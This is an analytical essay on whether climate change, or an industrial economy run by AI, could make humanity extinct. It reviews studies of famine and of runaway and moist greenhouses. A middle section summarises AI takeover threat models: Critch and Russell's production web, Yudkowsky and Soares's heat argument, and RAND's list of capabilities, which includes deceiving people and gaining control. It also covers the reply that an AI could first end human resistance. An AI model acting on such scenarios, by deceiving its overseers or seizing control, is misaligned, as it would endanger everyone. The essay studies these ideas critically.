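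Kemp builds his own extinction story around the same events. In it, the world is 4°C hotter by 2075, partly because machine learning used more energy than expected, and NATO has begun spraying. A nuclear war stops the spraying, and the Earth warms by 4.5°C within decades. A modified smallpox virus escapes from an abandoned laboratory, and the survivors can't rebuild industry because earlier generations used up the easily reached fossil fuels. Kemp calls the story speculative. Each detail makes this exact sequence less likely, but a full estimate would have to add the probabilities of all the other sequences that end in extinction.

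### Starvation in a world 8 to 12°C hotter

Kemp and colleagues want researchers to study how the climate behaves at extreme temperatures, how warming could cause mass death, what makes societies fragile, and how all of this would interact with other global dangers. They suggest testing existing models of the world economy against a standard set of disasters. They also want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

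Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023), in *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality*, attempt part of this. They model food supplies in a world that warms by 8 to 12°C or more by 2100, a scenario from World3, the computer model behind the 1970s report *The Limits to Growth*. They speed up the changes in crop yields projected under RCP 8.5, the hottest of the standard pathways, and compare the food available in each country with what its people would need. According to their summary, about 6 billion people starve by 2100, though their results section gives about 5 billion.

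Richards and colleagues say that the scenario is artificial. Halstead put the chance of even 6°C of warming at well under 1% with 2022 policies. The model also holds cropland fixed as yields fall, so nobody farms land that was once too cold. It leaves out fish, grazing animals and new kinds of food, and assumes people do little to adapt. Richards and colleagues accept that some of these choices probably exaggerate the number of deaths.

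Other choices probably make the estimate too low. The model includes calories but not vitamins or protein, and its economies keep growing through the famine. Speeding up the yield projections also sped up the farming improvements they included.

The death toll still seems much too high. Kemp cites an estimate that a full-scale nuclear war could kill more than five billion people, with most of the cold arriving almost at once. It would be surprising if warming over eighty years, which gives farmers time to move and change their crops, killed about as many. Even if the model is right, at least two billion people survive. The model's result is some evidence that extreme warming could cause a global catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether the survivors would die out.

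### Do extreme scenarios already get too much attention?

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that catastrophes deserve study but deny that researchers neglect extreme scenarios. RCP 8.5 and its successor make up roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on climate impacts, even though many experts now consider them implausible. The estimate that 2 billion people will live in extreme heat uses a different pathway, but that pathway assumes heavy reliance on coal in 2100 and no climate policy.

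Both sides may have counted correctly, because a study can use the hottest pathway but cover only the next few decades, before warming reaches 3°C. It would then count as research on an extreme scenario but provide little information about extreme temperatures.

Burgess and colleagues think a more plausible high-end pathway would lead to between 2.1 and 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Economists project that warming in that range would do damage equal to about 2% to 15% of world output, and even on a pessimistic economic path, income per person more than doubles in most countries. Burgess and colleagues also warn that fear of catastrophe can lead to terrible policies. Predictions made in the 1960s and 1970s of disastrous overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. That history is a good reason to be careful when talking about worst cases,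 but it isn't evidence about how likely they are.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answer that their critics confuse high warming with catastrophe. The climate might respond strongly to modest emissions, and a fragile society might collapse after modest warming. They distrust the economic models, and point out that even superforecasters can't predict geopolitical events more than a year ahead. (If so, that undermines high estimates as much as low ones.) They list five layers in which things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of society and the human response. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers are independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is:

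1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The 5% is the chance of a catastrophe, not of extinction, and it assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause that catastrophe. This is hard to believe of the first two layers, because high emissions and strong warming only hurt people through their impacts. The 99% chance that each layer holds is also an assumption, and using 99.9% instead would lower the 5% to 0.5%. Kemp and colleagues remark that the layers are not really independent, apparently as a reason to expect something worse than 5%. But if failures tend to happen together, the chance of at least one failure is lower, and if they always happened together, it would be only 1%.

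Sources still disagree about how much warming is plausible. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist*, most estimates of the worst case for 2100 are now 3°C or less. Skeptical Science's *Getting climate risk wrong* argues that nobody can yet rule out more than 4°C, even if emissions follow the expected path. Climate Action Tracker's range goes up to 3.4°C, so 3°C seems too low for a worst case.

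### How far should ignorance raise the estimate?

Baum argues that uncertainty makes a global catastrophe more likely. Suppose the best guess is that warming will kill 1% of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe is 25%, and the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The chance of passing the threshold is about 1 in 600 if one standard deviation is a factor of three, and about 1 in 12 if it is a factor of ten.

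This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction. The wider curve gives a 1 in 44 chance that warming kills more than 100% of humanity, which is impossible. A curve for the death toll also doesn't account for how much harder the last survivors would be to kill than an average person, since they would probably live in the safest places. Baum doesn't estimate the risk. He thinks people should treat climate change as a serious global catastrophic risk until research shows otherwise, which doesn't imply any particular number.

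The lack of research is more directly a reason not to lower an estimate. Someone might start with a 1 in 1,000 chance that there is a route from warming to extinction, then hear that researchers have looked for one and found nothing. If the search would have found nine out of ten such routes, the estimate should fall to about 1 in 10,000, but if it would have found only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 1 in 1,100. Kemp and colleagues make a good case that the search so far has been closer to the second kind for routes that run through war, famine and geoengineering. But a poor search is no reason to raise the estimate above its starting figure.

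Past research might show whether estimates of a risk tend to rise or fall. Kemp says that for many ecological risks, "the more we know, the worse the threats appear". The IPCC tracks five broad concerns about warming, such as extreme weather and damage to ecosystems. Its latest report rates all five as very high risks somewhere between 1.2 and 4.5°C, whereas the previous report gave only two that rating. But none of the five is extinction, and some other threats now look less severe. The upper end of the estimated range for climate sensitivity has fallen. Baum says an early study of nuclear winter found cooling of up to 35°C in some regions, while later models found around 10°C.

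There is little reason, then, to raise the low estimates of direct risk very far, since even Kemp doubts that heat or hunger alone would kill everyone. The indirect risk is much harder to estimate. Suppose extinction required failures in all five of Kemp's layers, each with a 1% chance. The risk would be 1 in 10 billion if the failures were independent, and 1 in 100 if they always happened together. The truth must be somewhere in between, but neither side has measured how closely such failures are linked, so an indirect estimate like 80,000 Hours' 1 in 10,000 is largely a guess about that.

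## Two views of whether AI-driven industry could end human life by accident

Halstead and Kemp both mostly imagine a future in which people still run the economy that is heating the planet. But in 2024 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand the economy over to machines and die out as a result, with pollution as one possible cause of death. In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for ways in which AI could kill everyone and concluded that none of the ones it studied could happen by accident.

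### The production web

Critch had already described the process with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). The paper sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society according to who is responsible. It illustrates the first category, harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, with a story about a "production web", a group of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from people.

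The story begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find it can do almost all their work, and another version learns to write software, including upgrades to the original. Within a few years, machines can do nearly every job faster and more cheaply than people. Some companies keep human workers on principle, but they lose business to competitors that don't. Few people object at first, because goods get cheaper, living standards rise in almost every country, and most of those who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

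Automated companies also prefer to trade with one another, since deals with human-run companies take longer. Eventually companies in materials, property, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing form a closed loop. The manufacturers' robots can build almost anything if the other companies provide materials, a site and electricity. Each company pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals its software learned by imitating human executives.

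Then things slowly go wrong. Auditors can't work out how the companies make so much so cheaply, because there are few records a person could read. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies, which no longer have to please anyone, use up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, and damage the climate. In the best ending, people shut the companies down and then face decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst, they go to war with the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

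Critch and Russell think competition could lead companies run by AI to kill everyone without intending to, if people can't agree on when to slow down. The companies would stop protecting people because it was no longer profitable. A company that poisoned all its customers today would go out of business, but a machine-run company that sold only to other machines could poison every human on Earth and keep all its customers.

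Climate change plays only a small part in their argument. It is one item in the story's list of damage, and they give no temperature for it. They separately cite the fossil fuel industry as something people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. They use the politics of climate change to show that people might fail to stop a harmful industry, but they don't draw on climate science to argue that such an industry could kill everyone. They illustrate the harm itself with algal blooms, which live on sunlight and materials from the sea and sometimes release toxins that hurt swimmers. They also list pollution among the harms that AI's creators might knowingly allow for profit, but in a separate category for cases where a particular group is responsible.

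Critch and Russell say that tobacco, too, was very hard to regulate for many years. This example also shows that governments can eventually restrict an industry that kills its customers, but it took them decades, and an automated industry might do its damage much faster. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage afterwards, which they could not do with an extinction.

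The story gives no quantities, and some of the damage it describes is much more plausible than the rest. Running out of oxygen is the hardest part to believe. The air contains about 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen, and burning a tonne of carbon uses about 2.7 tonnes of it. Burning all 3 trillion tonnes of carbon in Halstead's highest estimate would therefore use about 8 trillion tonnes of oxygen, or 0.7% of the total, plus a little more for the hydrogen in the fuel. To make the air unbreathable by using up oxygen, an industry would have to consume far more of it than burning fossil fuels could.

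Farmland would be much easier to lose. Suppose automated industry covers 1% of the world's land and doubles its area every three years. It would cover half the land after about 17 years and all of it after about 20. Most of the loss would come in the last few years, so people might not see it as an emergency until very late. But people own most of that land or live on it, so this could happen only if they sold it or had lost the power to keep it.

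### Critch's 50 per cent

Critch later called this process "industrial dehumanization" and estimated its probability. He thinks there is an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. This includes a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities and die out as a result. In most of these cases, he expects extinction to become unavoidable before 2030 and everyone to be dead before 2040. The other 50% is the chance that people get through that stage but die out after gradually ceding control of the Earth to machines. He expects them to cede control mostly between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

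The second path is possible only if humanity avoids the first. The 50% therefore implies that if people keep control of the early systems, their chance of dying out anyway is 50/65, or about 77%.

That is very high for an outcome that requires several things to happen. Machines have to take over every industry they need to keep themselves going. People have to fail to stop them. The resulting economy has to do enormous damage, and the damage has to kill everyone rather than nearly everyone. For these four steps to have a combined probability of 77%, each would need to be about 94% likely given the ones before it. Critch could answer that the steps are closely linked, or that there are several routes to the same end. But the figures are his personal judgement, and they are far above most other people's. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI is less than one two-hundredth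 of Critch's 85%. (Their 2022 tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and some of those forecasters may have become more worried since.)

The 50% is also not an estimate of the chance that industry will make the Earth uninhabitable. Critch says people could die through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three, and he doesn't say how likely each is. He names pollution here but not climate change. If machines killed most people in a war, that would not be side-effect extinction, so someone could accept the whole 50% and still think habitability loss was unlikely. The other 35% may also include some side-effect extinction, because Critch would count it as a loss of control if an AI system escaped control and then built an economy that killed everyone.

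He thinks people would let this happen because some of them will be content with it. He calls this attitude "successionism", meaning acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the change and to become more powerful as it proceeds, until they die too. The AI systems might obey their owners perfectly throughout, so better methods of making AI obedient would not prevent this outcome.

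Critch bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. This evidence is informal, and some of those developers might feel differently if extinction were imminent. Even if he is right, this small minority would still have to prevail over everyone else.

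Successionism also means that his scenario is not an accident in the ordinary sense. Someone who builds a machine economy knowing that it will probably kill everyone has not made a mistake, even if killing people was never the purpose. The same is true, with much lower stakes, of people who knowingly warm the planet by burning coal.

Some people who accept much of Critch's picture doubt that the slow path would have time to matter. If AI were capable of running a whole economy, someone could probably use it to kill everyone much sooner, deliberately or by mistake. Critch agrees that the faster routes are the more likely cause if everyone is dead by 2035, but his timeframe for the slow path extends to 2050.

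A better objection is that most wealth and political power belong to people who would strongly oppose their own extinction. On the slow path, they would have years to notice what was happening, and very capable, obedient AI systems to help them understand it and agree on a response. If Critch's 77% is right, they would have little chance of succeeding.

Critch thinks people should still try to protect industries that serve humans and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, so that powerful businesses have a financial interest in keeping people alive. His own company uses AI to help patients prepare for medical appointments. The plan could fail if industries serving machines grew so much faster that they left little land or energy for the others. Critch accepts that it would work only if people kept some economic or political power, which he expects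 them to lose.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on heat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Lawfare quotes the main claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) with anything like current techniques and understanding. The danger they describe comes from an AI with aims that nobody chose rather than from competition between companies, so it belongs mostly in Critch's 35%.

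They think such an AI could kill people without malice. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Soares argues that whatever an AI wanted, it could probably get more of it by collecting more sunlight and running more computers. It would keep building, and people would die as ants do when someone puts up a skyscraper.

According to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky pointed out on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* that the Earth can radiate only so much heat. If fusion power plants and computing centres kept multiplying, he said, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, so a large enough economy would warm the planet even if it emitted no greenhouse gases. Replacing coal with fusion would reduce carbon dioxide emissions but would not prevent this warming.

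The closing story of Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes further. The Listener's review mentions an AI that boils the oceans dry by using them as coolant, and one that surrounds the Sun with machinery and leaves the Earth in darkness. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the ending is their best guess about what is physically possible, though the exact technologies are speculative. For the boiling oceans, they refer to Robert Freitas's work on "ecophagy", the consumption of a planet's ecosystems by machines that copy themselves. They don't mention climate change there, and Soares doesn't use it to explain how people would die as a side effect. Pollution may have a small role in their account. Mindplex's critical review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, summarises the book as claiming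 that waste heat or industrial by-products alone would make the Earth uninhabitable.

The low estimates for climate change are a poor reply to this argument, because it starts from physics rather than the history of fossil fuels. Halstead's estimate is low mainly because he doubts that people will burn all the fuel they could recover. Cheap low-carbon energy could replace coal, but it would not limit waste heat and might increase it. People's dislike of living on a hotter planet would matter only if they still had some influence over the amount of industry.

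However, an outcome can be physically possible without being likely. The danger from heat depends almost entirely on how much the economy grows, because a machine economy only slightly larger than today's would release far too little heat to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't really matter how close a superintelligence could get to the limits of technology, because the consequences would be terrible anyway. That may be true of their argument as a whole, but it isn't true of the part about heat.

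Yudkowsky also thinks that a superintelligence might kill everyone on purpose, to stop people from building a rival. If it did this early on, he could be right that everyone would die and that industry would eventually make the Earth too hot to live on, but the heat would not have killed anyone. The more likely someone thinks deliberate killing is, the less accidental overheating adds to their estimate of the total risk.

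### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, led RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, with two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

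A single convincing scenario would disprove this, so they tried to find one. They considered only complete extinction, not the collapse of society. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They didn't try to calculate a probability, because they doubted that such numbers were much use to governments. They looked at how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, three dangers that people often describe as existential.

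They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and they are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland. They could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

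According to RAND, if AI merely sped up the kind of warming that is already happening, people would move to places where they could still live, even if that meant the poles. This agrees with Halstead and 80,000 Hours. But industry can also produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for a very long time. RAND concluded that a large enough release of these gases could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

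The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it, since people could in principle do so themselves.

This finding suggests that the risk of extinction from ordinary warming is low partly because carbon dioxide is a fairly weak greenhouse gas and the supply of fossil fuel is limited. The planet can still be overheated, and an economy that changed the atmosphere in some other way would not necessarily have the same limits.

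RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of the three ways:

1. the objective of killing everyone
2. control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". But he thinks someone might accidentally create an AI with all four of these capabilities. If that AI then caused human extinction, it would do so deliberately, even though its builders had not intended it.

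### Does extreme heating have to be deliberate?

According to The Sociable, RAND's report argues that overheating the planet "could not be done unintentionally" because it would involve hiding the work from human observers. Nobody hides something for years without a purpose, so whoever did it must have meant to cause harm.

But industry has been adding carbon dioxide to the air for more than two centuries without hiding it. Scientists measure the gas and governments publish their emissions, but the concentration keeps rising. A polluter has to hide only if the people watching would otherwise stop it. RAND could reply that people would react far more strongly to heating that was going to kill them than they have to about 1.4°C of warming. That is reasonable to expect if governments can close factories, but in the production web story people can see the damage and have lost the ability to close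 anything.

Some of RAND's other requirements also depend on people being in charge. The Sociable reports that RAND assumed, in the disease scenario, that the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. This is a good argument against an accidental extinction in the near future, because if machines still needed human engineers to keep the power on, an economy that was killing people would break down before it had killed them all. The production web, by definition, no longer needs those engineers. It also already controls its own factories, and it would need to deceive people only while they could still interfere.

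That leaves the objective of killing everyone, which the companies in the production web don't have. RAND thinks an AI would need this objective, which makes sense for war or disease, because some people would survive in remote places and something would have to go after them. But if the whole planet became too hot to live on, those survivors would die without anyone having to look for them. RAND's best reason for thinking that extinction requires an intent to kill everyone is therefore weakest for the one climate scenario it considers lethal.

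RAND examined a world close to today's with a hostile AI added. It did not examine a huge economy that had stopped serving people, so its finding about accidents is not much evidence against Critch. The report concludes only that extinction would not be plausible without intent "in the three scenarios examined in this study".

RAND's work doesn't show that Critch is right either. Even if a gas could make the Earth uninhabitable, automated companies wouldn't necessarily release enough of it by accident. They would need a use for the gas, or for a process that emitted it, and would have to let a great deal of it escape. They might not bother to fix leaks unless the gas was valuable. Critch doesn't estimate what such companies would make or how much they would pollute, and RAND had no need to.

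Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that people end up with an economy they can't stop, and a 1 in 20 chance that such an economy makes the Earth uninhabitable. The risk of accidental extinction by this route would be 1 in 200. Both numbers are invented, but someone could believe them and still accept everything RAND found about hostile AI. A critic arguing for a much lower figure would have to show either that people are very likely to keep control of industry or that even a gigantic economy would leave some of the planet habitable.

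The report also warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. People could therefore die out even if enough of them survived the first catastrophe to rebuild, which makes extinction look somewhat easier than the report's main test suggests. Kemp has a similar worry that warming could hold back survivors, and neither scenario requires anyone to hunt them down.

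### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, published a response to RAND a month later. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, diseases and the climate. It argued that to rule out extinction, the researchers would have had to predict every method available to something much more intelligent than they are. This is a fair criticism of any claim that AI could not kill everyone. It is less damaging to the report, in which RAND judged one scenario to be a true extinction threat and couldn't rule out another.

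Its main objection is that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take over. The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. An AI could likewise use limited force, or it could win people over with propaganda and pay them to do what it wanted. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it needed. RAND tested whether an AI could exterminate a population that was free to resist, and the Observatory thinks it should have asked how an AI might first end the resistance.

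This is a good point about RAND's method, because many of the obstacles RAND describes, such as international monitoring and communities that isolate themselves, would be much easier to overcome for an AI that already governed the world. But the Observatory says only that such an AI could cause extinction "if desired", and doesn't explain why it would want to. The Germans who occupied the Netherlands did not go on to kill the whole population, and an AI takeover could likewise leave people powerless but alive for a very long time.

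The reply also doesn't address RAND's claim about accidents. RAND's argument that extreme heating must be deliberate depends on the AI needing to hide its factories, and the Observatory could easily have answered that an AI that already ruled would not need to hide them. The Observatory would then have had to explain how those factories could heat the whole planet beyond what people can survive, a question about energy and temperature that its reply doesn't address.

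## How hot burning fossil fuels could make the Earth

Burning coal, oil and gas is one cause of industrial overheating that scientists have studied in detail. The worst outcome anyone has proposed is a runaway greenhouse, in which the planet heats until its oceans evaporate. Nearly all the models suggest that fossil fuels can't cause one. A moist greenhouse, a hot but stable climate in which water vapour reaches the upper air, is harder to rule out. Even without either, burning all recoverable fossil fuels might warm the planet by 10°C.

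### How a runaway greenhouse works

Warming adds water vapour to the air, and the vapour traps more heat. If the surface averaged 47°C, vapour would make up about a tenth of the air near the ground. But Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain that this ordinary feedback does not run away, because a warmer surface still sends more energy to space.

A runaway greenhouse effect begins when a warmer surface no longer sends more energy to space. Much of Earth's heat now escapes at wavelengths between about 8 and 13 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs little, but enough vapour in the air would block these wavelengths too. Heat would then escape only from a layer high in the atmosphere, whose temperature hardly depends on how hot the ground is, so the ground could get another 50°C hotter without the planet losing more energy. In the formula for the warming from doubled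 carbon dioxide, 1.2 / (1 − feedback), this happens when the feedback reaches 1.

A steam atmosphere can therefore emit only a limited amount of heat. Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, put the limit at 282 watts per square metre, about what a bare surface at −8°C would emit. Earlier calculations had given 310. According to *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), later studies have broadly confirmed the lower figure. Earth absorbs 239.4 watts of sunlight per square metre, about 43 watts less than the limit.

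If a planet absorbed more energy than the ceiling, its surface would keep heating until it reached roughly 1,100 to 1,300°C. At that temperature, the surface would emit shorter wavelengths, some of which can pass through steam, so the planet could again emit as much energy as it absorbed. No liquid water would remain. Venus probably went through something like this.

### Why carbon dioxide is a poor way to start one

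Carbon dioxide heats the surface without directly increasing the sunlight that the planet absorbs. Doubling the amount in the air holds back about 3.9 watts per square metre at first, but once the surface has warmed enough, the planet emits about 240 watts again and is no nearer the ceiling on how much it can emit. Heat from machines would add to the 240. Goldblatt and Watson report that simple models produce no runaway greenhouse even with 100 bars of carbon dioxide, about a hundred times the pressure of the whole atmosphere today.

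Carbon dioxide could make Earth extremely hot even without a runaway greenhouse effect. *Climatic Consequences of Very High Carbon Dioxide Levels in the Earth's Early Atmosphere*, a 1986 paper, estimated that 10 to 20 bars of the gas would have given the young Earth a surface temperature of 85 to 110°C without a runaway, even though the Sun was fainter then.

Warming can also increase the amount of sunlight Earth absorbs, because it changes clouds and adds water vapour, which absorbs some sunlight. Goldblatt and colleagues calculated that a cloudless steam atmosphere would absorb 294 watts per square metre, slightly more than the 282 it could emit. Earth might therefore have two stable climates under today's Sun, the present one and a sterile one. Between them lies a range of temperatures at which Earth would emit more than it absorbed, and so cool down again.

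Greenhouse gases shrink this safety margin. The maximum excess of emission over absorption was 24 watts with preindustrial levels of greenhouse gases, 18 watts with 936 parts per million of carbon dioxide (the level that RCP 8.5 reaches in 2100), and 8 watts with 3,000 parts per million and a lot of extra methane. At 30,000 parts per million, the excess had disappeared, leaving no stable temperate climate.

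These calculations treat the atmosphere as a single column of air and represent low clouds only by making the ground more reflective. James Kasting, who did much of the early work on runaways, thinks the real Earth is probably stable even with far more carbon dioxide. His group's model came close to a runaway at about 12 times the preindustrial concentration, or 3,300 parts per million, only under the most alarmist assumptions. According to Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*, he and Goldblatt disagree mainly because clouds cool the planet slightly more in Kasting's model.

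In RAND's scenario, industry releases gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. Such gases could lower the ceiling itself if they absorbed strongly in the window. When Goldblatt and colleagues made 1% of their model atmosphere ammonia, one of the strongest absorbers at these wavelengths, the ceiling fell by only 6 watts. Adding 1% carbon dioxide as well brought the fall to 8 watts. Such gases could still make the Earth far too hot for people, but probably without boiling the oceans.

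The strongest warning about a runaway greenhouse came from the climate scientist James Hansen, who wrote in 2009 that burning all the conventional fuels plus tar sands and tar shale would make one "a dead certainty". Goldblatt and Watson think the danger he described is a moist greenhouse. Hansen later changed his mind. *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide*, a 2013 paper he co-wrote, concluded that no plausible human emissions would cause a true runaway. It also points out that people use the term for anything from melting ice sheets to Venus-like conditions. Some have used it for the point at which a climate model crashes, but a crash probably shows only that the model was run outside the conditions it was built for.

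### Adding wind and weather

Goldblatt told Scientific American that the three-dimensional models of the time were poorly suited to simulating these extremes. Researchers have since adapted some models for very humid air, and the results are mostly reassuring about the risk of a runaway greenhouse effect.

The main reason is that humidity varies across the real atmosphere. Air rises near the equator, loses its water as rain, and sinks over the subtropics, where heat escapes easily through the dry air. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, found that these dry regions let the planet as a whole emit more than 282 watts per square metre. In their model, a runaway began only when incoming sunlight averaged 375 watts, 10% more than today's 341. Both sunlight figures are measured before reflection, and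 Earth absorbs about 70% of that light. The Sun is brightening, but it will take at least a billion years to get that bright.

*First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet, 2023) found the same threshold with 376 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a threshold of 400 watts with none. *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun* (Wolf and Toon, 2015) used a different model and found no runaway even with 21% more sunlight.

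Chaverot and colleagues also simulated what happens after a runaway starts. The surface took more than a century to warm by about 80°C, and by then the oceans had lost only the equivalent of a 15-metre layer of water. People would therefore die long before the oceans were gone. The runaway was also hard to reverse. After starting it with 400 watts of sunlight, they could not stop it by reducing the sunlight to 375 watts, but reducing it to 350 was enough.

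### The moist greenhouse

Today, a very cold layer of air several kilometres up freezes out nearly all the water vapour before it can rise further. In a much hotter climate, this layer moves up into thinner air, and vapour makes up a larger share of the air passing through it. Sunlight then splits the water molecules in the upper air, and the hydrogen escapes to space. Scientists usually say a moist greenhouse has begun when vapour exceeds about 0.1% of the upper air, roughly a hundred times its present share.

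Losing the oceans this way would take a few hundred million years. Halstead notes that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would return to natural levels after hundreds of thousands of years, about a thousand times sooner. Because the water loss is so slow, *Climate variations on Earth-like circumbinary planets* describes a planet in this state as eventually rather than immediately uninhabitable, but that description doesn't account for the heat. A moist greenhouse might have an average surface temperature near 60°C, compared with about 15°C today, and few if any people could survive a week of that without artificial cooling.

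Most three-dimensional studies of this state increased sunlight but not carbon dioxide. Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, tested increases in both. They simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean, with no sea ice and no seasons. When they raised carbon dioxide from 354 to 770 parts per million, the planet warmed by 4.6°C and then stabilized. At 1,520 parts per million, it kept warming until the average temperature passed 57°C. As the winds weakened, tall clouds spread over the subtropics and trapped heat, causing this warming. The planet stayed hot even when they cut carbon dioxide back to 770 parts per million.

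Burning enough coal could take the concentration past 1,520 parts per million, but Popp and colleagues say the real Earth would need more carbon dioxide than their simulated planet, which started about 6°C warmer. They also say that in another version of their model, quadrupling carbon dioxide causes 6°C of warming. Multiplying the simulated planet's threshold by four puts Earth's somewhere between 3,100 and 6,100 parts per million. This fits the results from that other version, which stayed stable at 4,480 and became unstable by 8,960.

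The conversion is less reassuring if it uses the simulated planet's own sensitivity of 4.1°C per doubling. Then 6°C is only about one and a half doublings, and the threshold falls to between 2,100 and 4,200.

Other models give higher thresholds or none. Goldblatt and Watson cite a figure of somewhat over 10,000 parts per million. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) describes the threshold as still debated, with some studies putting it as low as 6 millibars of carbon dioxide, or about 6,000 parts per million. In Leconte and colleagues' model, the upper air stays so cold and dry that a moist greenhouse never happens. Even the same researchers can get different answers from the same model. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, recount that Wolf and Toon found stable, fairly mild climates with 15.5%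 more sunlight in one study, and an abrupt jump to a much hotter state with 12.5% more in the next.

| Source | What begins | Carbon dioxide, parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| Popp and colleagues | Moist greenhouse on a warmer, ocean-covered planet | Between 770 and 1,520 |
| Popp and colleagues, roughly converted to Earth | Moist greenhouse | Between 2,100 and 6,100 |
| Goldblatt and Watson | Moist greenhouse | Somewhat over 10,000 |
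| Goldblatt and colleagues | Runaway | Between 3,000 and 30,000 |
| Halstead | Runaway | At least 3,000 |

One reader of Halstead's report objected that he had treated an average temperature of 67°C as the threshold for a moist greenhouse and the loss of the oceans as its main danger. The reader thought 67°C was roughly where the planet would end up. In the reader's view, warming might become unstoppable after only about 10°C, and the rest might follow within decades. Halstead replied that someone else had raised problems with the same passage and that he needed to revise it, though he still thought Ord's estimate was too high.

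In Popp and colleagues' model, the planet's climate became unstable at an average temperature of about 27°C, roughly 12°C hotter than the Earth is now. In two other models they compared with theirs, the climate became unusually sensitive only at about 37 to 42°C.

But the correction weakens Halstead's estimate less than it might seem to. His model of direct risk already assumes that everyone dies at about 10°C of warming, and its result is low because he thinks people are very unlikely to burn all the fossil fuels.

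### How much carbon there is to burn

Fossil fuels in the ground contain far more carbon than people could extract. 80,000 Hours cites an IPCC figure of 18.6 trillion tonnes, but the highest estimate it found for the recoverable amount is 2.86 trillion, close to the top of Halstead's range of 1 to 3 trillion. 80,000 Hours says that burning 3 trillion tonnes would raise atmospheric carbon dioxide to around 2,000 parts per million.

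That looks slightly too high. Every 2.13 billion tonnes of carbon adds one part per million if all of it stays in the air, so 3 trillion tonnes would add about 1,400, for a total of about 1,830. The oceans and plants would absorb a good deal of it, too. Another estimate of the peak is 1,600. Halstead's central figure of 7°C of warming is about what 1,400 parts per million would eventually cause at 3°C per doubling:

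278 × 2^(7/3) ≈ 1,400

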